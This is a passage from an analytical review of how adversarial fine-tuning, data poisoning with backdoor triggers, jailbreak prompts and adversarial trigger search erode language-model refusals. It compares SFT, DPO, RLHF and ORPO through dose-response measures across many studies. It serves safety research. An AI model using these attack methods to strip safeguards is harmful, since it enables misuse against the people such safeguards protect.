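The first curve misses the data by up to about four points. The second passes through all four data points, which proves little for the reason just given. The absolute IC50 hardly changes, since the data cross the halfway mark between 10% and 30%. The relative IC50 changes by almost a third because it depends on the curve's floor, and no dose was high enough to show where that floor is.

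Noise also makes the IC50 uncertain. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap between two copies of Llama that differed only in their random seed. If chance made Model A look nine points safer at 20 examples, and a researcher attributed the whole difference to the IC50, the estimate would rise from 20 to 29. If chance made it look nine points less safe, the estimate would fall to about 14. Noise shifts the estimate less when the curve is steeper, because a small change in dose then produces a large change in safety.

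A sound way to express this uncertainty is to train several copies of the model at each dose, then resample the runs and test requests with replacement and refit the curve a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting IC50s is an approximate confidence interval. The copies need different seeds because sampling more responses from one fine-tuned model measures that model more precisely but doesn't show how results vary between seeds. *First derivatives at the optimum analysis (fdao)* (2018) offers another way to estimate the uncertainty of fitted parameters, with a modified Hill curve for cell death as an example.

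### What counts as the dose?

Several quantities could serve as the dose of a fine-tuning attack, and they don't vary together, whereas a drug's dose can be measured by weight.

The obvious ways to measure the dose are the number of harmful examples and their proportion in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared the two for backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that carried the trigger, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

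The choice of unit seems to matter even more in their pretraining experiments. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model therefore seems more than 20 times as fragile as the smallest if the dose is measured as a percentage of training tokens, but about equally fragile if it is measured in documents.

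This may not hold for attacks without a trigger. A trigger keeps the poisoned behaviour separate from the rest, so clean examples don't contradict it. When an attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests without a trigger, refusals in the same dataset train it to do the opposite. This is presumably why a hundred of them cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate so much in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. Researchers should report both the number and the proportion.

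The dose could also be measured in weight updates. In the 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 lost most of its safety within six updates, while the number of examples stayed at a hundred. The absolute IC50 was about three updates. Souly, Rando and colleagues also found that their attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch (the examples used for one update) contained more of them. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each update uses.

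The loss of safety also depends on the size of each update, so doubling the learning rate can have some of the same effect as adding data. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports that changing only the learning-rate schedule substantially raised the harmfulness of models protected by two existing defences, while a third defence was unaffected. An IC50 measured in number of examples therefore means little unless the researchers also publish their training settings.

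Dose could also be measured by how far fine-tuning moves the model, using either the size of the change in its weights or the divergence between its old and new outputs. This would let researchers compare attacks that use different kinds of data. But this distance is more like the concentration of a drug in the blood than the size of the pill, because it is partly a result of the attack. It also doesn't directly measure the resources an attacker needs. And two changes of equal size can have very different effects on safety, since one might alter the model's refusals and the other its prose style.

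Even with a fixed unit of dose, potency depends on what the examples contain. *Application of Kriging Models for a Drug Combination Experiment on Lung Cancer* (2018) describes a Hill-based model for combinations of three drugs in which both the IC50 and the slope vary with the proportions of the drugs. A harmful dataset is also a mixture, so examples about fraud, examples about weapons, and a combination of the two may each have a different curve.

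The training method can matter even more. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tested six fine-tuning methods on four safety-aligned models, and only one was effective on Gemma 2. A team that left out that method might have concluded that no dose could break the model. An IC50 is therefore specific to the model, attack and test used, just as a drug's IC50 is specific to the cell line and assay.

### What real dose series look like

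Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment on dose and model size, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful, so the highest dose was 100 harmful examples. In the part of the experiment closest to an ordinary attack on refusals, the harmless examples were passages from books and the harmful ones were answers to harmful questions. They trained each model for five passes over the data and measured how much its StrongREJECT score rose on 50 requests.

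Larger models generally lost more safety. After five passes, harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, had risen by an additional 0.063 (standard error 0.020) for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If that is the natural logarithm, harmfulness would rise by about 0.15 more in a model ten times as large. Larger versions of Gemma 2 probably lost less safety than smaller ones, though this may be because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable.

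Bowen and colleagues did not fit Hill curves; their main comparison averages the rise over the four non-zero doses, a rough version of the area under the curve. A larger average for big models could mean that they lose their safety at smaller doses, or that they end up worse at every dose. One hint comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the disadvantage of large models after one pass over the data was smaller at low poisoning rates. There was no clear sign of this from the second pass onward. The number of passes is also a kind of dose, so a comparison after one pass can differ from the same comparison after five.

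They also found that examples vary greatly in potency. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests worded as a known jailbreak. After fine-tuning on data in which 2% of the examples were harmful and used the same wording, it refused 4%. With the plain harmful examples, OpenAI's checks blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o at every non-zero dose, so they could not plot a dose-response curve.

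Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, covered a much wider range of doses. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about finance, health, law or coding, of which 10% to 90% were correct. They then tested each model in its own field and on unrelated questions designed to detect emergent misalignment. These are the results for obviously incorrect data in two fields:

| Incorrect data | Dangerous financial answers (of about 100) | Misaligned answers, finance model | Dangerous legal answers (of 100) | Misaligned answers, legal model |
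|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| 75% | 51 | 9.5% | 37 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 72 | 22.5% | 87 | 29.7% |

The same models thus have two very different curves, depending on which behaviour is measured. For dangerous advice in the model's own field, the finance model loses half its safe behaviour at around 75% incorrect data, and the legal model does so somewhere between 75% and 90%. For misaligned answers to unrelated questions, neither model comes close to losing half, so there is no absolute IC50 in the range tested. The change was even sharper with subtle errors, where the legal model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% at 75% incorrect data to 46.5% at 90%. The coding models gave no misaligned answers at any dose.

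The article's text warns of a steep loss of safety with as little as 10% incorrect data, but the misalignment figures in its own tables stay at zero until more than half the data is wrong. (The table for health repeats the finance figures exactly, so it is best ignored.)

A test can also miss changes that have already happened inside a model. In a small exploratory experiment, an independent researcher fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The researcher compared their activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) with those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations moved 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with 10% they moved 45% as far. Yet on the first set of test questions, automatic judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all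 the advice was bad. With better questions, found by automated search, the lowest proportion of bad advice at which they did so fell to 50%.

The halfway dose is a little above 10% when measured by activations and at least 50% when measured by behaviour. It isn't clear which figure deserves more weight. The activations might shift only because the model has absorbed some false medical claims, without becoming worse behaved in general. The shift could also be an early sign of a wider change that ordinary questions don't reveal. The experiment was too small to show which explanation is right, and it covered only one kind of bad data.

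Refusals can disappear at much lower doses. In September 2026, researchers in Zurich and Tübingen published *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which tests a new alignment method. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, here harmfulness, from a model's activations. The team took a copy of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been stripped out and trained it to produce activations that the probes classed as harmless, refitting the probes as the model changed. They then attacked the resulting models, and the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 400 conversations, of which between 0% and 100% were harmful. They repeated each attack with three seeds. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests, where higher is worse:

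| | Before the attack | 0% harmful | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Trained against 16 probes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct's safety goes from almost intact to almost fully broken between the first two doses, then stays flat. Its IC50 must be below 20%, or 80 conversations, but it could be 5 conversations or 70, because there are no measurements between those two doses. Fitting a Hill curve would still produce an IC50, but the value would be close to meaningless.

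The probe-trained model fits a Hill curve even less well. It lost its safety after fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone, and was somewhat less harmful when a fifth of the data was harmful. A Hill curve can only rise or only fall, so it can't describe this. A more basic problem is that a model at 0% harmful data has still been through a full round of training, so 0% isn't a dose of zero. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that further fine-tuning overrides the small weight update that stores the probe-trained safety.

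Measuring the dose by the share of harmful conversations also overstates how much of the text was harmful. The harmless conversations were longer, so the 20% dose was only 7% harmful by tokens, and the 80% dose only 55%. Measuring the dose in tokens would shift the curve to the left.

Doses transfer poorly between experiments, as a comparison with the earlier Llama 3 8B series shows. In that series, 100 harmful examples in 1,000 gave a harmful score of 16 out of 100, whereas here 80 in 400 gave 0.86 out of 1. The increase from 10% to 20% harmful examples isn't enough to explain the gap, since the curve fitted to the earlier series predicts a score of only about 38 at 20%. The experiments also used different harmful data, harmless data, training settings and scoring methods, any of which could be responsible.

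### Attackers choose the dose

In medicine, side effects limit the dose. An attacker with open weights has no such reason to stop at the IC50, and moving from 20 harmful examples to 40 takes little extra effort. Doubling a model's IC50 would therefore hardly hinder an attacker. Raising it a thousandfold might, if good harmful data were scarce or computing were expensive. The closest thing to a side effect is damage to the model's abilities, which is why Hossain and colleagues set a limit on it. A defence could succeed if any dose large enough to remove the refusals also ruined the model.

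The IC50 is more relevant when someone other than the attacker limits the dose. A company selling fine-tuning might catch most harmful examples but miss a few, or a well-meaning customer might have some in a large dataset. In both cases the low-dose end of the curve matters most, so the dose that removes 5% or 10% of safe behaviour would be more useful than the dose that removes half.

Plateaus also make the midpoint less informative. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the attack success rate against a DPO-aligned model rose from 0% to 67% after 100 harmless examples and reached only 68% after 5,000, so nearly all of the increase happened before the first measurement. Other attacks follow different curves. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that when an attacker repeatedly varies and retries a refused prompt, success grows as a power law in the number of attempts, sometimes changing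 to exponential growth. For those attacks, the exponent and the point where growth becomes exponential describe a model's resistance better than a Hill slope would.

An average over prompts can also hide the worst ones. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) scores each prompt by the highest probability of harm among the model's responses, then reports the share of prompts scoring above 0.4 and the score at the 90th percentile. For Qwen-3.5-4B, safety training with SFT reduced the share from 43% to 35%, but the 90th-percentile score rose slightly, from 0.707 to 0.738. A curve based on averages would show an improvement, even if the highest-scoring prompts could do the most damage.

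No published study appears to have fitted an IC50 to compare alignment methods under adversarial fine-tuning. The nearest equivalent, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), tests hostile prompts instead. It measures an attack's dose by the computation used, including any needed to generate the prompts and judge the responses. Its main measure is the average computation per request at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests. The study reports this for four checkpoints of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters: the pretrained model, and the same model after SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It used three kinds of attack and allowed up to ten attempts per request.

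Computation is a sensible unit because attackers pay for it, and it puts cheap and expensive attacks on one axis. The results still depend heavily on the attack, so no single number describes how hard the DPO checkpoint is to break. The figure was 41 trillion operations with stock jailbreak templates, 80 trillion when another model rewrote the prompts, and 521 trillion when an algorithm used the checkpoint's own weights to search for an effective prompt.

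The threshold is also a problem because it is fixed at 50% of all requests. A model that already complied with 40% before the attack would reach it after losing only a sixth of its safe responses. If an attack doesn't succeed on half the requests within ten attempts, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the figure as infinite, which happened to the SFT checkpoint with two of the three attacks. With the third, the stock templates, the figure was 52 trillion operations. The success rate after ten attempts was 50%, give or take two points, so a very slightly lower rate would have made that figure infinite too.

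## Does RLHF hold up better than supervised tuning or DPO?

There is no reliable evidence that RLHF holds up better than supervised tuning or DPO. In the broadest direct comparison, RLHF models were either the most or the least robust, depending on the attack data, the kind of fine-tuning and how the loss of alignment was measured. In another experiment, a DPO model collapsed about as badly as SFT versions of the same model. Neither experiment varied only the alignment method, so RLHF could still have a moderate advantage that they failed to isolate.

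### Three models and ten harmful examples

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, attacked three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2-7B-chat had been aligned with both SFT and RLHF, Mistral-7B-Instruct with only SFT, and Beaver-7B, a research model, with only RLHF by the team's classification. The researchers gave each model 50 requests from StrongREJECT without a system prompt and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses. They then fine-tuned the models on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers and tested them again, repeating each attack three times.

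Before fine-tuning, Llama gave harmful responses to 2% of the requests, Beaver to 40% and Mistral to 64%. This table shows the effect of fine-tuning on ten examples, using either LoRA (which uses less compute because it trains only a small correction to the weights) or full fine-tuning. The final rates and safety retention are calculated from the published starting rates and increases.

| | Llama 2 (SFT and RLHF) | Beaver (RLHF) | Mistral (SFT) |
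|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before | 2% | 40% | 64% |
| **LoRA:** rise | 88.7 points | 38.7 points | 24.7 points |
| ASR after | 90.7% | 78.7% | 88.7% |
| Safety retention | 9.5% | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| **Full fine-tuning:** rise | 41.3 points | 40.0 points | 27.3 points |
| ASR after | 43.3% | 80.0% | 91.3% |
| Safety retention | 57.9% | 33.3% | 24.2% |

Measured by the rise after LoRA, the SFT model is the most robust and Llama is by far the most fragile. Measured by end point or retention, Beaver moves into first place and Llama is still last. Under full fine-tuning the order by end point and retention is Llama, Beaver, Mistral, so the model that had looked worst now looks best. (Llama still has the largest rise, by about a point.)

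The rise is the least informative of these measures because the models finished at similar levels, so it mostly reflects how safe each one was to begin with. Gong and colleagues also ran a fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, which started at 2%, 6% and 30% and finished at about 89%, 86% and 80%. With the LoRA results in the table, this makes six models, which started up to 62 points apart and finished within 12 points of one another.

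Retention is also a weak measure here because Mistral had only 18 safe responses to lose. The gap between Beaver and Mistral after LoRA, 35.5% against 31.4%, equals less than one of those 18 responses. Mistral's starting rate is also uncertain. The same classifier put it at 78% on the full StrongREJECT set, and human judges put it at 76% on the 50 requests. Llama's results are more reliable because it started with 49 safe responses out of 50 and the drop under LoRA is very large.

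None of the attacked models in the table became incoherent. Each model's average accuracy on three ability tests changed by less than five points, and Beaver's went up.

### Bracketing the IC50

Two doses can bracket the absolute IC50, the dose that removes half of a model's original safe responses, but they aren't enough to fit a curve. This point comes when the ASR reaches 51% for Llama, 70% for Beaver and 82% for Mistral.

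Gong and colleagues used two harmful datasets, each in 10-example and 100-example versions. Llama refuses most of the requests in the harsher dataset, which was used above. The milder one includes requests for legal, financial and health advice, and the classifier flagged Llama's responses to 45 of its 100 requests as harmful even before any attack. Each cell below gives the ASR after fine-tuning on 10 examples, followed by the ASR after fine-tuning on 100.

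| | ASR at the halfway point | Harsher data, LoRA | Harsher data, full | Milder data, LoRA | Milder data, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 51% | 91%, 88% | 43%, 87% | 8%, 75% | 34%, 61% |
| Beaver | 70% | 79%, 86% | 80%, 86% | 48%, 83% | 68%, 81% |
| Mistral | 82% | 89%, 92% | 91%, 95% | 89%, 89% | 89%, 91% |

With the harsher data and LoRA, Llama, Beaver and Mistral all have an IC50 below 10 examples. With full fine-tuning on the same data, Llama's IC50 is between 10 and 100, and the other two are still below 10. With the milder data, Llama and Beaver are between 10 and 100 and Mistral is below 10 under either kind of fine-tuning.

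The milder data alone favour the RLHF models. Halving the safety of either one took more than ten mild examples, while ten were always enough for the SFT model. Beaver's result under full fine-tuning is fragile, because its 68% is one question short of its halfway point and the three runs varied by more than one question. For Mistral, losing half its safety means giving nine fewer safe responses.

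The content of the ten examples also seems to matter more than the alignment method. Llama had already complied with seven of the ten requests in the small version of the milder dataset, so training on them presumably had little effect. When the researchers replaced that set with ten requests that all three models had refused, Llama's ASR after LoRA was 49%, up from 8% with the original set, although the runs varied widely.

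The amount of training on the ten examples differed between models. Under LoRA, Llama was trained for ten passes over them, Beaver for seven and Mistral for two. Under full fine-tuning, Llama had the fewest passes but took larger steps. The settings also changed between the 10-example and 100-example attacks, which may be why Llama's ASR after LoRA is slightly lower with 100 examples than with 10. Varying the settings is a reasonable way to test whether a model can be broken, because an attacker would choose settings that suit the target, but it is a poor way to compare the effects of different numbers of examples.

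Newer models aren't obviously more resistant. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also fine-tuned models with LoRA on ten harmful examples, and found attack success rates above 70% for Gemma-2-2B on all three of its harmful test sets and from 72% to 79% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Why three models can't settle it

The alignment method does not seem to be the main thing that determines how well a model resists fine-tuning, since the two RLHF models, Beaver and Llama, differ widely. Under LoRA with the harsher data, Beaver keeps 35.5% of its safe responses and Llama keeps 9.5%. The model closest to Beaver is Mistral, which had no RLHF. An attack that edits particular associations stored in the weights, without retraining the whole model, also broke Llama but had little success with Beaver or Mistral.

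The obvious reason is that different organisations built these models from different pretrained models, with different safety data and very different amounts of it. Mistral is an especially poor representative of SFT. Its developer placed little emphasis on safety training and suggested a system prompt to make the model behave more safely, which Gong and colleagues removed for their main tests. Its starting ASR of 64% is therefore weak evidence of what SFT can achieve when a developer uses it seriously for safety. In the experiments with Llama 3.1 below, SFT on refusals alone reduced the starting ASR to zero.

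What the study does confirm, like the 2023 attack on the same Llama model, is that RLHF is no guarantee.

The same study has a result that looks better for RLHF, and it comes from harmless data. The team fine-tuned the three models on 1,000 mathematics problems:

| | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Beaver | 40% | 48% | 38% |
| Mistral | 64% | 90% | 80% |

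Under full fine-tuning, the two RLHF models are similar, with Llama keeping 92% of its safe responses and Beaver 87%. Mistral, the SFT model, keeps only 28%. These figures seem to come from single runs on 50 requests, so a change of eight points is only four requests, but Mistral's drop is too large to dismiss for that reason. The difference could still be due to the amount of safety training rather than the method. A model with little safety training might lose its safe behaviour when fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whichever method its developer used.

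Gong and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with SFT on 1,000 instructions paired with safe responses. The Llama copy that had been through full fine-tuning on mathematics became much less safe, going from 10% to 61%, while a copy that had been through the harmful attack improved from 86% to 64%. The similar final rates suggest that the new data affected safety much more than the model's earlier training did. The team concluded that this SFT had compromised the safety Llama gained from RLHF. A possible reason is that many "safe" responses in such datasets engage with the request harmlessly instead of declining it, which would teach a model to stop refusing, but the team didn't test this.

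### SFT and DPO on the same model

A better comparison applies different methods to one model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closest for SFT and DPO. The researchers used SFT to make two safer versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one with 256 safety examples and the other with about 10,000. The larger set paired toxic or harmful requests with explicit refusals written by GPT-4o. They also aligned a version of Llama 3.1 with DPO on safety preference data. All three models gave no harmful responses to the HEx-PHI requests before the attack, so the comparison avoids unequal starting points.

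The attack was fine-tuning on harmless examples from Alpaca, and the figures for the first three rows are averages over two random seeds with full fine-tuning:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | ASR before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT on 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT on about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
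| DPO | 0% | 66.96% | 67.88% |

After 100 harmless examples, safety retention is 33% for DPO, between the two SFT versions at 14% and 40%. After 5,000, DPO is level with the better SFT version. The amount of SFT data makes a 26-point difference at 100 examples, more than three times the gap between DPO and the SFT version trained on more data. All four versions have an absolute IC50 below 100 examples, but the exact values are unknown because no smaller dose was tested.

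*When Safety Routing Breaks* takes this as a hint that aligned models are fragile in general, whichever algorithm is used. That seems right for SFT and DPO, but the comparison has some weaknesses. The DPO run had its own preference data and training settings, so the algorithm wasn't the only difference. Meta had also already used both SFT and DPO in the safety training of Llama 3.1 Instruct, according to *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. The versions labelled SFT therefore had SFT added on top of both methods, and the experiment compares only the last layer of safety training.

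The 5,000-example column deserves less weight than the other. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples cut the Instruct model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 69% to 28%, where guessing would score about 25%. After 100 examples, the score was 55%. A model this degraded by 5,000 examples is barely usable, so a difference of a few points in ASR between two such models means very little.

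The result also depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, the larger SFT run raised the share of safe responses from 45% to 90%, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought it back down to 47%, erasing nearly all of the gain from the extra safety training. The model kept 52% of its safe responses on StrongREJECT and 40% on HEx-PHI, so 100 examples is just below the IC50 (the number that halves the share of safe responses) on StrongREJECT and above it on HEx-PHI.

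Oddly, adding a small amount of safety training could leave a model less safe after later fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the Llama 3.1 version with 256 extra safety examples was 10 points more harmful than the original Instruct model. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B (72.4% against 63.6%), and with both models on a second harmless dataset. On Llama 3.1, the gap was larger with LoRA. After 100 harmless examples, harmfulness was 2.4% for Meta's original model, 24.5% for the version with 256 extra safety examples, and 11.0% for the version with 10,000, although both safety-trained versions had started at zero.

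*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also reports that fine-tuning on harmless data alone removed the safety of all four probe-trained models, but not that of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. In both papers, the original developer's alignment withstood light fine-tuning better than alignment that researchers added later. If this holds generally, laboratory rankings of alignment methods such as SFT, DPO and RLHF might not carry over to a company's full post-training, because a team with a modest budget can apply each method only lightly.

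The loss of safety was easy to reverse in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 experiments. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after an attack with 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after an attack with 5,000. This helps a company that fine-tunes its own model in good faith and checks the result, but it doesn't stop an attacker who wants to remove the refusals.

### What is missing is RLHF itself

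Answering this question would require aligning copies of one pretrained model with SFT, DPO, RLHF with PPO, and AI feedback, using the same requests and about the same effort for each, then attacking every copy with several different amounts of adversarial fine-tuning. None of the studies discussed here did this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* lists the absence of RLHF with PPO among its limitations and acknowledges that other objectives might be more resilient. *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, which studies how to remove and restore safety, also left out RLHF because of the computing it requires and because human feedback is expensive to collect.

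Other studies compare some of these methods but test attacks other than fine-tuning. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse harmful requests, using SFT, SFT on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and ORPO, a preference method explained below. They found that the training method changes how a model computes its refusals, and that no method met all their goals, which included refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components. Their attack steers the model's internal activations without changing its weights. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) compared DPO with SFT on safe responses when an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and DPO did worse. Neither result shows what would happen under hostile fine-tuning, but both are reasons to doubt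 that the methods are interchangeable.

The DPO result might not carry over to RLHF, even though the two methods share an optimum in theory. RLHF also trains on any harmful responses the model still produces, which could affect how much of the model's behavior the safety training changes. But this might make no difference after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

### The method used for the later fine-tuning

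The method used for the later fine-tuning can change the results at least as much as the alignment method does. Ten harmful examples took Llama 2 to 91% under LoRA and 43% under full fine-tuning. A hundred harmless ones took Llama 3.1 Instruct to 2.4% under LoRA and 75.4% under full fine-tuning. The experiments also used different data and training settings, which probably explain much of why LoRA was more damaging in the first but far less so in the second.

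Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, asked whether the training objective affects how much safety a model loses while it learns something harmless. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on school mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity, using six objectives, and repeated part of the work on four other models. The objectives included ordinary SFT, DPO and KL-regularised fine-tuning, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, much as RLHF does. Two others were conditional fine-tuning, which tags training examples as "safe" or "unsafe", and inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will associate the behaviour with the request and not learn to behave that way in general.

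The sixth was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation with preferences. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}.$$

$P$ is the probability the model gives to a response, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the model to write the preferred response. The second trains it to make that response more probable than the rejected one. DPO has only a term like the second.

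After fine-tuning, the team tested the models with five well-known jailbreak prompts. They concluded that the objectives hardly differ when the training data is small (25,000 to 50,000 tokens) and then diverge, with SFT and DPO becoming the most vulnerable and ORPO and KL regularisation containing the damage. Their own averages fit this poorly:

| Average ASR | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
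|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

On mathematics, where the claimed pattern should be clearest, SFT has the second-lowest rate and KL regularisation the highest. ORPO looks better than most of the other methods there, but its 95% confidence interval overlaps with SFT's. In the other three subjects, all the averages lie between 10.8% and 12.4%, with intervals of nearly two points either side, so the methods can't be meaningfully ranked.

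These averages cover every amount of training data, so they could hide differences between the methods at the largest amounts. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and inoculation prompting 9.3%, and the model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of mathematics problems, against 60.0% for ORPO. For one of the jailbreaks, SFT and DPO do end up the most vulnerable. The sensible conclusion, much weaker than the paper's, is that ORPO may protect a model somewhat during long fine-tuning on some kinds of data.

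ORPO also had an advantage in its training data. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as the same for every objective, but the preference methods need rejected responses, and the team supplied unsafe ones. ORPO and DPO therefore trained the model on safety as well as mathematics. DPO benefited little from this, which suggests that ORPO's imitation term matters or that the differences are mostly noise.

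The methods differed more clearly when the models were asked questions designed to detect narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. With 400,000 tokens or more, the models trained by SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting gave more answers that fit these traits, while ORPO and KL regularisation produced no significant change. A penalty for drifting from the original model might therefore preserve some parts of its character without making it harder to jailbreak.

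### When the fine-tuning is hostile

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* compared methods for deliberately making models unsafe. The researchers used 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B with four versions of SFT, including LoRA, and with DPO and ORPO. For DPO and ORPO, they labeled the harmful answer as the preferred one. Three automatic judges voted on the models' responses to 1,900 harmful questions.

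ORPO did the most damage overall. LoRA needed the least data. Training on 13 questions, one per category, substantially raised the harmfulness of every model except Gemma 2. DPO was a much weaker attack. In the main results it fell in a middle group with several forms of SFT, but in the tests that varied the amount of data it was largely ineffective at every dataset size.

The researchers' explanation is that DPO can make a refusal less likely without teaching the model what to say instead, while ORPO does both. This fits the two loss functions and resolves the apparent conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose results favoured ORPO as the safer choice. ORPO pulls the model firmly toward whichever response the trainer labels as preferred, and Vennemeyer and colleagues gave that label to safe responses, while the other team gave it to harmful ones.

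Attackers aren't limited to examples and preference pairs either, as Microsoft found that reinforcement learning can also remove the alignment of many open-weight models.

The ranking changed when the methods were used to repair damaged models. DPO generally restored safety best, though it did less well on models that attackers had broken with LoRA, and it somewhat reduced Llama 3.1's general ability. The researchers suggest that good safety data contains many kinds of acceptable response, and that supervised tuning copies their surface features while preference methods learn how they differ from unacceptable ones. Over five rounds of attack and repair with ORPO, both the attacks and the repairs became slightly less effective each round.

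Gemma 2 complicates any ranking of alignment methods. The 9-billion-parameter model resisted all four versions of SFT, even with the full 390 examples, and only ORPO broke it. Google aligned it with RLHF, but RLHF alone does not explain its resistance, because Zhipu AI also used RLHF for GLM-4, one of the models that 13 examples broke. Size or some detail of training within the Gemma family may also matter, because *RefusalGuard* broke the 2-billion-parameter model with ten examples and LoRA. The researchers who attacked the larger model suspect that the safety data made the difference, but they could not check because the companies have not released it.

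## Does the comparison change when the attack is a prompt?

It does. Some models trained with RLHF or a similar method resist hostile prompts far better than models that learned to refuse by imitation alone. But the gap shrinks, vanishes or reverses when researchers train the same model with each method, so it probably comes largely from how much work the developers put into safety. Resistance to prompts is also a poor guide to resistance to fine-tuning. Llama 2 rarely complies with harmful requests in the prompt tests below, yet fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples removes most of its refusals.

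### Thirteen models and a search for hostile strings

An adversarial trigger is a string of tokens, usually nonsense, that an attacker adds to a harmful request. Attackers find triggers by automated search, often using the weights of the model under attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested triggers on 13 open models. Six had safety training with RLHF or DPO: Llama 2 Chat (7 and 13 billion parameters), Google's Gemma (2 and 7 billion), and two versions of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from AI feedback. The other seven, which had no such training, were Vicuna and Guanaco (two sizes of each), Koala, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5.

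The first experiment took triggers found on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on all 13 models, using 25 AdvBench requests and Llama Guard as the judge. The average rise in attack success rate was close to zero for all six preference-trained models. The triggers worked on some of the others, such as MPT and Koala, but not reliably. OpenChat-3.5 also resisted them, although it had no preference training for safety.

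A borrowed trigger is a weak attack, so Meade and colleagues also ran the search directly on each model. For this test they added several models whose safety training consisted only of SFT. The number of search steps serves as the dose:

| Model | Safety training | Harmful responses, no attack | Rise in ASR after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | SFT and RLHF, by Meta | 0% | 0 points |
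| Starling 7B (β) | Preference training with AI feedback | 1.0% | 0 points |
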